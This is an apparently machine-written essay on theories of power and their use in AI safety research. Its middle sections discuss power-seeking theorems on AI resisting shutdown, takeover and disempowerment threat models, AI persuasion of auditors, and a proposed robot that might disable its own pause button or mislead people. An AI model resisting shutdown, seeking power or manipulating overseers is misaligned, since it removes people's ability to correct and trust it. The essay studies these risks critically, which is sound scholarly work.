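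Officials may guess that a minister wants tougher fraud checks and stop more payments before she says anything. The formula requires an act by the minister, w, and she has not performed one. Dennis Wrong argued that beliefs about what would happen are also evidence of power, and Dahl had already allowed for anticipation in *Who Governs?* when he credited voters with indirect influence.

In *The Faces of Power Revisited* (2021), Baldwin says that Dahl dealt with the problem in 1976, following work by his student Jack Nagel. Under the revised definition, A has power over B when A's preferences change B's behaviour, so the minister has power if her officials act on what she wants. The revision works less well for honest parents who stop claiming childcare benefit because they fear an investigation. If the authority wanted them to keep claiming, they are reacting to its power but not doing what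 it prefers.

More broadly, Baldwin argues that critics confuse Dahl's concept with one of his methods. Successfully starting or blocking proposals was only one of six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, and the 1957 definition also covers control over agendas and over what people want. Baldwin reports that Lukes conceded this last point in 2015, but replied that such a broad concept could not have guided the New Haven research. Both can be right, because the definition is broad but anyone who applies it only to recorded decisions will miss much of what it covers.

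### Power, justice and outcomes

A policeman who diverts traffic around an accident and a soldier who diverts it away from a captured parliament may each get 95% of drivers to turn. M is the same for both, so we cannot use it to tell which of them is justified. Dahl likewise left interests out of his definition of power. Baldwin quotes him as saying that if power and interests are defined independently, "we can still say anything we would otherwise be able to say". By the same reasoning, we can leave justice out of the definition of power and still say whether a particular use of power is just.

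Riker identified a different limitation, that somebody can have no power over other people and still decide the outcome. He imagined three people with equal votes and no influence over one another. On Dahl's measure, each has zero power over the others. On a rival measure by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, which calculates each voter's chance of casting the deciding vote, each has one third of the power. A government that relied on AI for most of its work could be a more troubling case. It might need little labour, tax or military service from its citizens, and so rarely have reason to get them to do anything, while still deciding whether they had food and somewhere to live.

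## Power as the ability to reach one's goals, the definition used in AI safety

Researchers who worry about AI takeover mostly use "power" in the sense of "power to", meaning how well an AI system could achieve its goals. Joe Carlsmith, quoted by the philosopher Adam Bales in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), defines power roughly as whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Money fits this definition because it is useful for goals as different as curing malaria and collecting stamps. An AI system alone on a distant planet could have a great deal of power in this sense, even with nobody to have power over.

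The definition is popular partly because it helps people predict what a capable AI system will do without knowing its goals. If power helps with almost any goal, they can expect the system to seek it. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals.

### The average best result

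*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as a number to test the thesis mathematically. The paper models the world as a finite set of states, and an agent moves between them by choosing actions. A reward function represents one possible goal by giving each state a value. The agent's power in a state is the best result it could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

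Suppose the agent can move to any one of k final states and must then stay there. Each state's value is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the highest. With one option, it gets 0.5 on average. With k options, the chance that every value is below x is x^k, so the highest value averages k/(k + 1). Three options give an average of 0.75, nine give 0.9 and ninety-nine give 0.99. Each added option raises the average, but by less than the one before.

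The full measure, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, also covers agents that keep moving:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best total reward the agent can get starting from state s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that has been switched off for good gets the same reward at every future step, and the formula gives 0.5, as in the case with one option.

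### What the theorems prove

A hypothetical robot can end up in either of two rooms or switched off. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 0.6 and 0.2 to these three outcomes, and being switched off gets the highest value in only two of them. In the other four, a robot that always acts optimally will stay on. The same holds for any three different values. With 99 rooms, the robot would do best to stay on in 99% of the assignments.

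Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if one action leads to a copy of everything that another action leads to, plus more, then the first action is optimal for at least as many ways of assigning the rewards. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of others. Whether or not the agent has a survival instinct, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

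Sometimes, however, the better choice is the one that gives less power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a case in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of randomly chosen goals. Similarly, suppose a traveller can reach any of three cities from the airport, but can reach two of them sooner from the railway station. The airport offers more options, but if she is equally likely to want each city, the station is the better choice two times out of three.

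The theorems also apply only to agents that act optimally in a finite world, though Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise. The proofs concern only the agent's own options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers anyone else.

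### When neither option gives more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops many of these assumptions. He considers any agent that maximises its expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, and supposes that we know almost nothing about what it values. Such an agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first leaves open everything the second does and something more, and it may accept some risk to get it. Surviving usually leaves more open than not surviving, because an agent that survives can still do nothing.

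Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of choices and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to take. To illustrate his proof, suppose a lottery decides who gets a job. Four candidates each have one ticket, and you may either remove one candidate or give one candidate two extra tickets.

| What you want | Chance of success if you strike out a name | Chance of success if you add two tickets |
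|---|---|---|
| Anyone but Smith | 100% | 83% |
| Only Jones | 33% | 50% |

Someone who merely dislikes Smith should strike him out, while someone who wants only Jones should add the tickets. Nobody can say which choice would be more useful to you without knowing which kind of person you are.

An important exception is the power to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, which almost any goal would make attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems with many competitors, for which seeking power takes resources and is risky. Its predictions are therefore clearest for the takeover scenarios that worry people most, but only if such a takeover is within reach.

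### Would real systems behave this way?

An agent may also turn down power that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the usefulness of power to AI systems is not enough for an AI takeover, because many of them would also have to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

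He doubts that the theorems support this. They suggest that a system that aims to disempower humans would resist being switched off, but they don't explain why it would have that aim. A robot whose goal is to save whales also has reason to stay on.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the robot's "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 final states and there are still only two rooms, the robot does best to enter Dreamland in 98% of the assignments. It seems much more likely that the number of available states is a poor guide to what a robot would do than that we could make robots safe by giving them enough sheep to count, because a sensible robot would care little which sheep it was counting. If so, the large number of states outside "off" is also not good evidence that the robot would refuse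 to be switched off.

A more serious problem is that developers do not choose an AI system's goals at random. Most of the possible ways to rank helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering an old lady put a crime first, but it is not just luck that a decently brought-up person wants to help her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reward functions may be more likely than others. How much training narrows the range of goals is an empirical question. Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked it to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what an AI agent does when it can act.

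The theorems show that an AI system would not need a strange or malicious goal to resist being switched off, but they do not establish how likely this is in systems that people actually train. Tarsney does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe, but points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

### From AI power to human loss

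Suppose that AI systems do gain a great deal of power. It may seem obvious that humans would then lose theirs. Bales sets out the tempting argument and shows why it fails:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So if AI systems gain power, others will lose it, and humans will probably be among them.

One party's gain is another's loss when the power is illegitimate power over people, since nobody can hold it without somebody being subject to it. But one party can gain "power to", the ability to reach one's goals, without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may get rich and so be able to do more, but her patients can do more as well. Tarsney gives a case in which nobody loses at all. Some friends ordering a pizza each have absolute power over it, because they are all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings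 anyone suggested. The case for expecting AI systems to gain power, from Carlsmith's definition to the theorems, is about power to, so the argument changes the meaning of "power" when it goes on to treat one party's gain as another's loss.

To repair the argument, someone has to explain how the AI's gain would harm people, and Bales distinguishes three forms that the harm could take:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. Bales's use of the word is looser than Pettit's, because he leaves open what makes power illegitimate, and he concentrates on cases where the AI actually uses it.
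- Incapacitation: people lose the ability to build a good life, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter or keep up their friendships.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

People could suffer one without the others. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left us the Earth, we might live very well but have no say in most of what civilisation did. In an AI-enabled coup, nearly everyone would lose their say, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human dictator would still be making the decisions.

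An AI system might seek power over people to make them work for it or to stop them from switching it off. How much power it would seek depends on whether its goals are broadly scoped, meaning that they cover long periods and large scales. A trading system that must advise on one share purchase within the next minute has little reason to control anybody, but a system that must make as much money as possible, indefinitely and by any means, might treat even minor human interference as a threat.

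But a very capable system may have no use for power over people. If it does every job better than we do, it doesn't need our labour, and if we cannot stop it, it has little reason to control us. Bales concludes that this route to disempowerment requires AI systems in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to need their labour or be at risk from them. He is unsure whether such a zone exists. Even within it, a system might prefer to pay people rather than force them, because people fight back and may have AI systems of their own.

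An AI system could endanger people even if they were useless to it. A farmer who takes all the water upstream ruins the crops of the villagers below without ever giving them an order. An AI system with broadly scoped goals might take the land, energy and materials that people need to live. This would incapacitate them without the system having direct power over them, and it does not depend on the Goldilocks zone. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems turn out to be insatiable and far more capable than humans, but he considers the arguments for expecting this speculative. He guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

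### Measuring human power

Since an AI's gain in power need not be our loss, researchers who want to protect human power have to measure it separately. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose making it the AI system's objective. Their imagined robot never tries to guess what a person actually wants. For each goal that she might have, it estimates the probability that she could achieve it, given her habits, her mistakes and what other people are likely to do. Her power is then

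W = log₂ (the sum of each probability raised to the power ζ)

where ζ is greater than 1, so that unreliable options count for less. In their experiment they set it to 2. The result is in bits. Someone who can be sure of any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of power, and someone with a single possible outcome has none. If she can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results that the other lacks, she has four possible outcomes but only a 50% chance of any that she aims for. The sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so she has no power either.

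Heitzig and Potham also want to stop the robot from giving some people more power at the expense of others. With their suggested setting, the robot in effect divides 1 by each person's number of sure options, adds up the results and tries to keep the total low. If Ann and Ben have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Leaving Ann with just one option would raise her part to 1, so the total would exceed 1 however many options Ben gained. The robot will therefore not leave Ann without a choice in order to give Ben more options.

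With a third person, this protection can fail. If Ann, Ben and Carla have two options each, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the robot leaves Ann with one option and gives the others ten each, the total falls to 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, and the robot prefers the lower total. A designer could raise the setting that controls aversion to inequality from 1 to 20. In a population of up to about a million, this would keep the robot from leaving anyone with only one option, provided that everyone started with at least two. But the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options.

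So far there is little evidence that the approach works. Heitzig and Potham tested it in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and the square she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of her way, without knowing where she wanted to go. But their analysis of other situations suggests that a robot that considered itself very helpful might disable its own pause button, and that it might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power, but they call for independent attempts to find flaws in the approach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also starts from each person's ability to reach particular goals and builds up to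 the long-term power of everyone together.

### A family's lost options

Suppose that before the Dutch tax authority stopped her payments in the benefits scandal, a mother could freely combine three choices: to work or stay at home, to keep her flat or move, and to save money or spend it. She had eight options, or 3 bits of power. Now she has no childcare and owes €30,000, so she can't work or save, and can choose only whether to keep the flat. That leaves her two options, or 1 bit. By the measure that Turner and colleagues use, her power has fallen from about 0.89 to 0.67. An investigator could compare such losses between Dutch citizens and others to find out whether one group lost more.

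These figures depend on which goals the investigator lists, and Heitzig and Potham deliberately give every goal the same weight. Losing the chance to keep a home counts no more than losing a choice between two brands of tea. The loss of self-government in a coup is also oddly small on this measure. If a citizen has a thousand options and only ten of them involve having a say in government, losing those ten reduces her power by about 0.014 bits, far less than the mother lost. The figure would rise if the new ruler was likely to take away other options later.

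The measure also leaves out who caused the loss and how. The mother would have lost the same 2 bits if a flood had closed the nursery and left her with the same debt. The number doesn't reflect that an official called her a fraudster or that the authority never answered questions.

An investigator could measure part of this relation by calculating the recipient's power under each decision the authority could make. If she has 3 bits when it pays and 1 when it doesn't, then 2 bits of her power depend on the authority, even in months when the money arrives on time. This is close to Dahl's comparison of what happens with and without an act, except that it concerns what she could do rather than what she does. The calculation would not show whether the authority had any right to stop the payments, or whether she could make it explain itself.

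## Lukes: power over the agenda and over what people want

A mother whose childcare benefit stops may argue with the tax authority and lose, find that no office will consider her complaint, or come to believe that she has nothing to complain about. Dahl's New Haven research concentrated on open disputes, like the first case. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power has a second face, the ability to keep issues from coming up for decision. In 1974 Lukes added a third, the ability to shape what people want so that they never form a grievance.

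### Keeping issues from being decided

Bachrach and Baratz, quoted in Lukes's *Power* (2005), held that people have power to the extent that they create or reinforce "barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts". They used the term "nondecision" for a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. For example, a council that dislikes rent control could leave it off the agenda, send it to a committee that never meets, or pass it and hire no inspectors.

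Issues can be kept off the agenda without anyone planning it. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the phrase "mobilization of bias" for the rules, beliefs and habits that regularly favour some groups over others. A council that hears complaints only on weekday mornings will hear fewer from people who work then, whatever the councillors intended.

The political scientist Nelson Polsby objected that infinitely many things fail to happen, so researchers can pick whichever non-event suits their politics. Bachrach and Baratz replied that researchers should look for people with grievances, including grievances that have never reached a public forum. Researchers who find no open or hidden conflict, they said, must presume that people agree. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes Bachrach and Baratz for not separating issues that someone covertly blocks from issues that a general bias keeps out. Dismissing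 an official might end covert blocking but would do little about a general bias.

### Gary and East Chicago

The standard evidence for the second face is Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which Lukes discusses at length. Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation when it acted, while Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant company, US Steel, which had built the city.

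Crenson argues that for years US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep anyone in Gary from raising the issue of pollution. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that pollution was terrible and then did nothing. One activist thought something might have been accomplished "if only there had been a fight". The company even influenced the content of the law that Gary eventually passed, without taking any action on it.

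Crenson then used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities to test whether the pattern was general. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, or where people were preoccupied with business development. Lukes notes that the correlations were rather low, mostly between 0.20 and 0.40 and at most 0.61. A factor with a correlation of 0.30 accounts for about 9% of the variation between cities, and one with a correlation of 0.61 for about 37%.

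The two-city comparison also can't show whether the dominant company or the strong party did more to delay action, because Gary had both. Some residents may have cared more about their jobs than about clean air. But Crenson answers Polsby, because he had a good reason to study this non-event, since a similar city next door had acted 13 years earlier. Lukes places the study on the border between the second and third faces, because Crenson also thought local institutions could limit what citizens cared about.

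### Who sets the agenda for AI?

AI companies' spending on lobbying is much easier to document than their influence. In the United States, firms that lobby the federal government must regularly disclose what they spend and which issues they raise, but not which side they took. Nor can disclosures show what Congress would have done without the lobbying.

In August 2025, a political network called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Dahl would call that money a base of power. A month earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported the freeze. Dahl would count this as a defeat for them. Bachrach and Baratz would also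 ask whether any state legislators had shelved their bills while the freeze was pending, and whether others now avoid the subject because they fear a well-funded opponent. An investigator could compare similar legislators who did and did not face that threat, much as Crenson compared cities.

Even a good comparison can miss influence if the investigator considers only one company at a time. Suppose two companies each warn a governor that they will cancel a data centre if she backs an audit law. Either warning alone would be enough to make her drop the law, and she drops it. She would still have dropped it without the first company's warning, so by Dahl's formula that company's power is 1 − 1 = 0, and so is the other's. Lukes says that both have exercised power in an "operative" sense, even though neither made a difference alone. To see their joint influence, the investigator has to ask what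 the governor would have done if both had kept quiet.

Companies can also affect which questions researchers study, because they fund research and control access to their models. But a large grant is not evidence that the money changed anyone's research, since companies may fund people who already share their interests. A better test would compare researchers who narrowly won a company's grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners more often dropped topics that were awkward for the company, the money probably had some influence. Governments can also put topics that are awkward for companies on the agenda. For example, a large 2026 study of AI persuasion, described below, has eight authors, five of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

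### How the families' complaints stayed off the agenda

The Dutch parents had plenty of grievances, so their case fits the second face of power (control over the agenda) better than the third (control over what people want). The tax authority did not answer their questions, which made its accusations hard to contest. The discrimination was visible only across many files, and each family saw just its own. The scandal stayed out of public view even after the government's own advisory bodies had warned about the benefits system.

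Unanswered letters alone do not show that anyone was suppressing the issue. If an official saw the pattern and hid it from parliament, for example, that would be evidence of covert control. The parliamentary committee blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, so a more general bias seems to be at least part of the explanation.

Keeping a question off the agenda can also protect people. The state secretary refused to reassess every compensated parent, which kept the question of who had really been wronged off the agenda but gave families certainty.

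### Shaping what people want

Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz were wrong to presume agreement whenever they could find no grievance. He argued that the most effective use of power is to prevent conflict from arising at all. He cites an Indian survey, discussed by the economist Amartya Sen, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. Sen saw the widows' answers as a sign that they had quietly accepted deprivation. Lukes also quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that Victorian men wanted a wife to be "not a forced slave but a willing one" and used education to make her so.

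In 1974 Lukes said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. By 2005 he thought this was a mistake. He now treated power as a capacity, and he accepted that someone can be powerful by advancing other people's interests, as a good teacher does. His original definition covered only one kind of power, which he calls domination, using the word more loosely than Pettit does. He also admitted that he had treated each person's interests as a single whole, when people have many interests that can conflict. For example, a steelworker in Gary had an interest in both clean air and keeping his job.

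An influence on our wants is power of this kind only if it works against something that matters to us. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Lukes quotes, points out that most of us like the food we ate as children, and it would be silly to say that our culture dominates us by giving us that taste.

### Open persuasion by AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence on AI's power to change minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The results below come from the first and third experiments, and the shifts in ratings are relative to a chat about a neutral topic.

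| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After another eight hours of coaching, 43 of them still trailed AI by 4.1 points. They matched AI only when it had to write at human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which suggests that its main advantage was the amount of information it could supply.

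In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

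Most of this is closer to ordinary argument than to the covert shaping Lukes has in mind, because participants could read the arguments and reject them. Lukes was torn about whether rational persuasion is power, since the persuader causes the other person to change her mind, but she freely accepts his reasons. However, participants seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally associated with persuasion, which makes the experiments look less like rational persuasion. If an AI system changes someone's mind with claims she can't tell are false, it has misled her, and Lukes counts the power to mislead as part of the third face when it works against people's interests.

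### Writing assistants with built-in opinions

Writing assistants can influence people less visibly, because their suggestions appear as part of the user's own text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant configured to favour one side. Those who used it were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's side.

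Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, extended this to more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the experiments in March 2026. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of its influence. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, though a news summary is a weak source for an effect size. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people pre-written arguments, and warnings about bias did not prevent the shift.

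People may miss AI's influence because they still feel the writing is their own. Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people and analysed 1,291 sessions of writing with AI. Writers spent much of their effort judging suggestions instead of developing ideas, but felt in full control because they could always edit the text. However, in the main experiment of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults who could edit AI-written paragraphs to reflect their own political opinions changed only 23% of them, usually slightly.

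*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search pages. People who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its stance than people who saw no summary.

These experiments show that AI can shift attitudes without people noticing, which is an important part of the third face. They do not show that the shift harmed anyone's interests, because someone who becomes slightly more supportive of letting felons vote may be better or worse informed than before. The researchers also added the bias deliberately, so the results show what a developer could do, not what any company has done.

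A developer could have this power without intending to. Lukes thinks people can exercise power unknowingly, provided they could have found out what they were doing. In his view, a drug company that fails to discover its product's dangers exercises power over its customers, but cigarette companies did not exercise such power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By that standard, a developer whose assistant happens to favour one side can no longer plead ignorance, because the experiments show how to check for this.

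### Who decides what people's real interests are?

An analyst who says that power has shaped people's wants against their interests must have some idea of what those interests are, apart from what people say they want. Polsby complained that this lets the analyst accuse people of "false consciousness" whenever they disagree with him. The political scientist Colin Hay found it deeply condescending because it treats the academic as enlightened and other people as too deluded to see what is good for them.

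Lukes first answered that B, rather than A or the analyst, identifies B's real interests by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy, especially independence from A's power. He points to women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped valuing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. He also cites mass conversions by India's Untouchables seeking to escape the caste system. If people reject their position as soon as they see a way out, their earlier silence probably didn't mean they fully agreed with it.

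The sociologist Ted Benton replied that the analyst still has to decide which conditions count as autonomous. When A's influence ends, C may be influencing B instead. The women's groups may have put pressure on their members too. In 2005 Lukes conceded that there is no definitive list of real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on the purpose and framework of the explanation, which the analyst must defend. This makes his view less presumptuous, but it also means two careful analysts could look at the same facts and disagree about whether power is present.

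The disagreement is smallest when the interest is hard to dispute, such as the interest of Gary's residents in not being poisoned. Suppose a benefits agency has wrongly refused money to 1,000 people. It randomly assigns half of them to its own AI assistant and half to an independent adviser, then asks them all whether they want to appeal. In the assistant group 20% do, compared with 50% in the adviser group. Researchers then show the assistant group their full files and explain how the agency configured the assistant. If the share who want to appeal rises to about 50%, that is good evidence of third-face power. It shows who shaped people's wants and how, what they would otherwise have wanted, and what they stood to lose.

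If the share stayed at 20%, the result would be harder to interpret. Perhaps these people prefer a quiet life, or perhaps the assistant still influences them despite the explanation, as biased suggestions still influenced people who had been warned about them in the autocomplete experiments. So the test can provide evidence of third-face power but cannot rule it out. The independent adviser might also have pushed people towards appealing. Researchers could check for this by using several advisers with different loyalties and comparing the results.

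### A coup that people welcome

Suppose a president controls the AI assistant that most citizens use, and over two years it persuades them that parliament is useless. When he closes parliament, they cheer. An investigator using Dahl's methods would look for someone whose resistance the president had overcome, and would find hardly anyone. On Lukes's view, the investigator should also examine why the citizens cheered, because the president may have produced that reaction.

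The fading effects in the experiments suggest that he would have to keep up the persuasion. Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist on whom Lukes draws, observed that a church keeps its followers by constantly repeating its arguments. AI makes such repetition easy. For a single referendum, however, the effect would need to last only until the polls closed. Among people who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it straight after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

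AI takeover could involve the same kind of power, with AI systems persuading people to hand over control. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them.

Such a seizure is hard to distinguish from a change that people would have wanted anyway, since every successful party persuades its voters. An investigator could compare the president's supporters with similar people who had used a different assistant. Lukes also recommends watching what people do when the apparatus of power relaxes, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, but a president with firm control of the state might never let it relax.

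## Weber: authority, bureaucracy and automated decisions

People often obey orders they dislike. A driver may think her parking fine is unfair and still pay it because she accepts that the council has the right to issue fines. This kind of obedience is central to Max Weber's theory of power.

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship "will be in a position to carry out his own will despite ...". He thought this was too broad for most purposes, because almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in that position. He therefore defined rule (*Herrschaft*) more narrowly, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a specific command.

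In Weber's example, a big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them but does not yet rule them. It would rule them if its managers could give the other banks orders and expect obedience whatever the orders said. Similarly, an AI company that doubles its prices has power over customers who cannot switch, but it does not rule them. It comes closer to ruling them if it tells them what they may use its model for and suspends those who disobey. Weber accepted that there was no sharp line between having this kind of power over people and ruling them.

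People may obey out of habit, affection, principle or self-interest. Weber thought these motives were not reliable enough to sustain a system of rule, so rulers also encourage the belief that their rule is valid. He called this legitimacy, and he distinguished three grounds for it:

- **Legal authority** depends on a belief that the rules are lawful and that office-holders may give orders under them. People obey a tax inspector about their tax but not about their choice of curtains.
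- **Traditional authority** depends on a belief that long-standing customs are sacred. People are loyal to whoever custom puts in charge, such as a hereditary chief.
- **Charismatic authority** depends on devotion to a leader who seems to have exceptional gifts, such as a prophet or war hero. It tends to disappear if he keeps failing. Chinese emperors had to do public penance for droughts and floods.

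Real cases usually mix these types of authority. Engineers at an AI company might follow its founder partly because their contracts require it and partly because they think he is a visionary.

### Why bureaucracy is efficient and hard to escape

Legal authority in its purest form works through a bureaucracy, a word Weber applied to companies, churches and armies as well as government offices. Weber (1921), in *Bureaucracy*, describes its main traits:

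- Each office has fixed duties, and rules limit what it can force people to do.
- Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal to a higher office.
- Officials keep written files, and they keep the organisation's money separate from their own.
- They have specialised training.
- The job is their main occupation.
- They follow general rules instead of granting favours case by case.

This is an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model to compare with real organisations. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021) notes that critics have called the model empirically inaccurate and advises against using it as a guide to designing public administration today.

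Weber's essay, reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, compares bureaucracy's advantage over other forms of organisation to that of machines over hand production. Trained officials who apply the same rules "without regard for persons" are fast, precise and predictable, so a shopkeeper can work out her tax without knowing who will handle her file. Officials also gain power from knowing their field and controlling the files, some of which they keep secret. Weber thought a trained permanent official would usually get his way in the end over a minister who was not a specialist.

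In a speech published as *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, Weber granted that no machinery in the world worked as precisely or as cheaply as bureaucracy, but he dreaded a world full of "little cogs" whose only concern was to become bigger cogs. He saw no way to stop this, and asked instead how to keep some part of humanity free of it. People who want to escape a bureaucracy normally have to set up their own organisation, which then becomes bureaucratic too. For example, a trade union that takes on a large employer soon needs membership files, paid officers and a complaints procedure.

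### How discretion moved to system designers

Even detailed rules require somebody to decide how they apply to awkward cases. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called teachers, police officers and welfare workers "street-level bureaucrats" because their everyday choices in effect become the policy that citizens experience. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis describe how computers changed this kind of work in the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines.

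| Type of bureaucracy | What the computer does | Who has discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Little more than store records | The caseworker who deals with the citizen |
| Screen-level | Leads the caseworker through fixed questions and templates | The caseworker, but much less than before |
| System-level | Handles routine cases from start to finish | The people who turn the law into software |

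In a system-level agency, hardly anyone decides individual cases. The remaining staff build the system, manage it or help the public to use it.

Suppose the law gives a larger grant to students who "live away from home". A caseworker could use her judgement to decide whether the rule covers a student who spends half the week at his parents' house. A programmer has to settle such cases in advance, perhaps by using the student's registered address, and may not realise that she is interpreting the law. A caseworker with 500 files who misreads the rule can harm at most 500 students, but the same mistake in the software affects every student in that position in the country.

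Automation seems to bring bureaucracy closer to Weber's model, since software applies the same rules to everyone. Bovens and Zouridis saw a constitutional problem, because software designers were in effect finishing the legislature's work with little supervision. They wanted agencies to publish the rules built into their software and to leave room for hardship cases. Their account fits offices that make large numbers of standard decisions much better than it fits schools or police patrols.

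### Robodebt: automated rule without legal authority

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period, such as a year. The scheme assumed that the person had earned an equal share of this total every fortnight. That assumption is accurate for people with steady earnings but can be badly wrong for everyone else.

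Take a hypothetical worker, with simplified benefit rates:

1. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, or $26,000 in all, and claims nothing.
2. She then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she has no earnings and correctly receives $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in all.
3. The software divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight.
4. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200, the software calculates that she should have received only $500 − 0.5 × $800 = $100 a fortnight.
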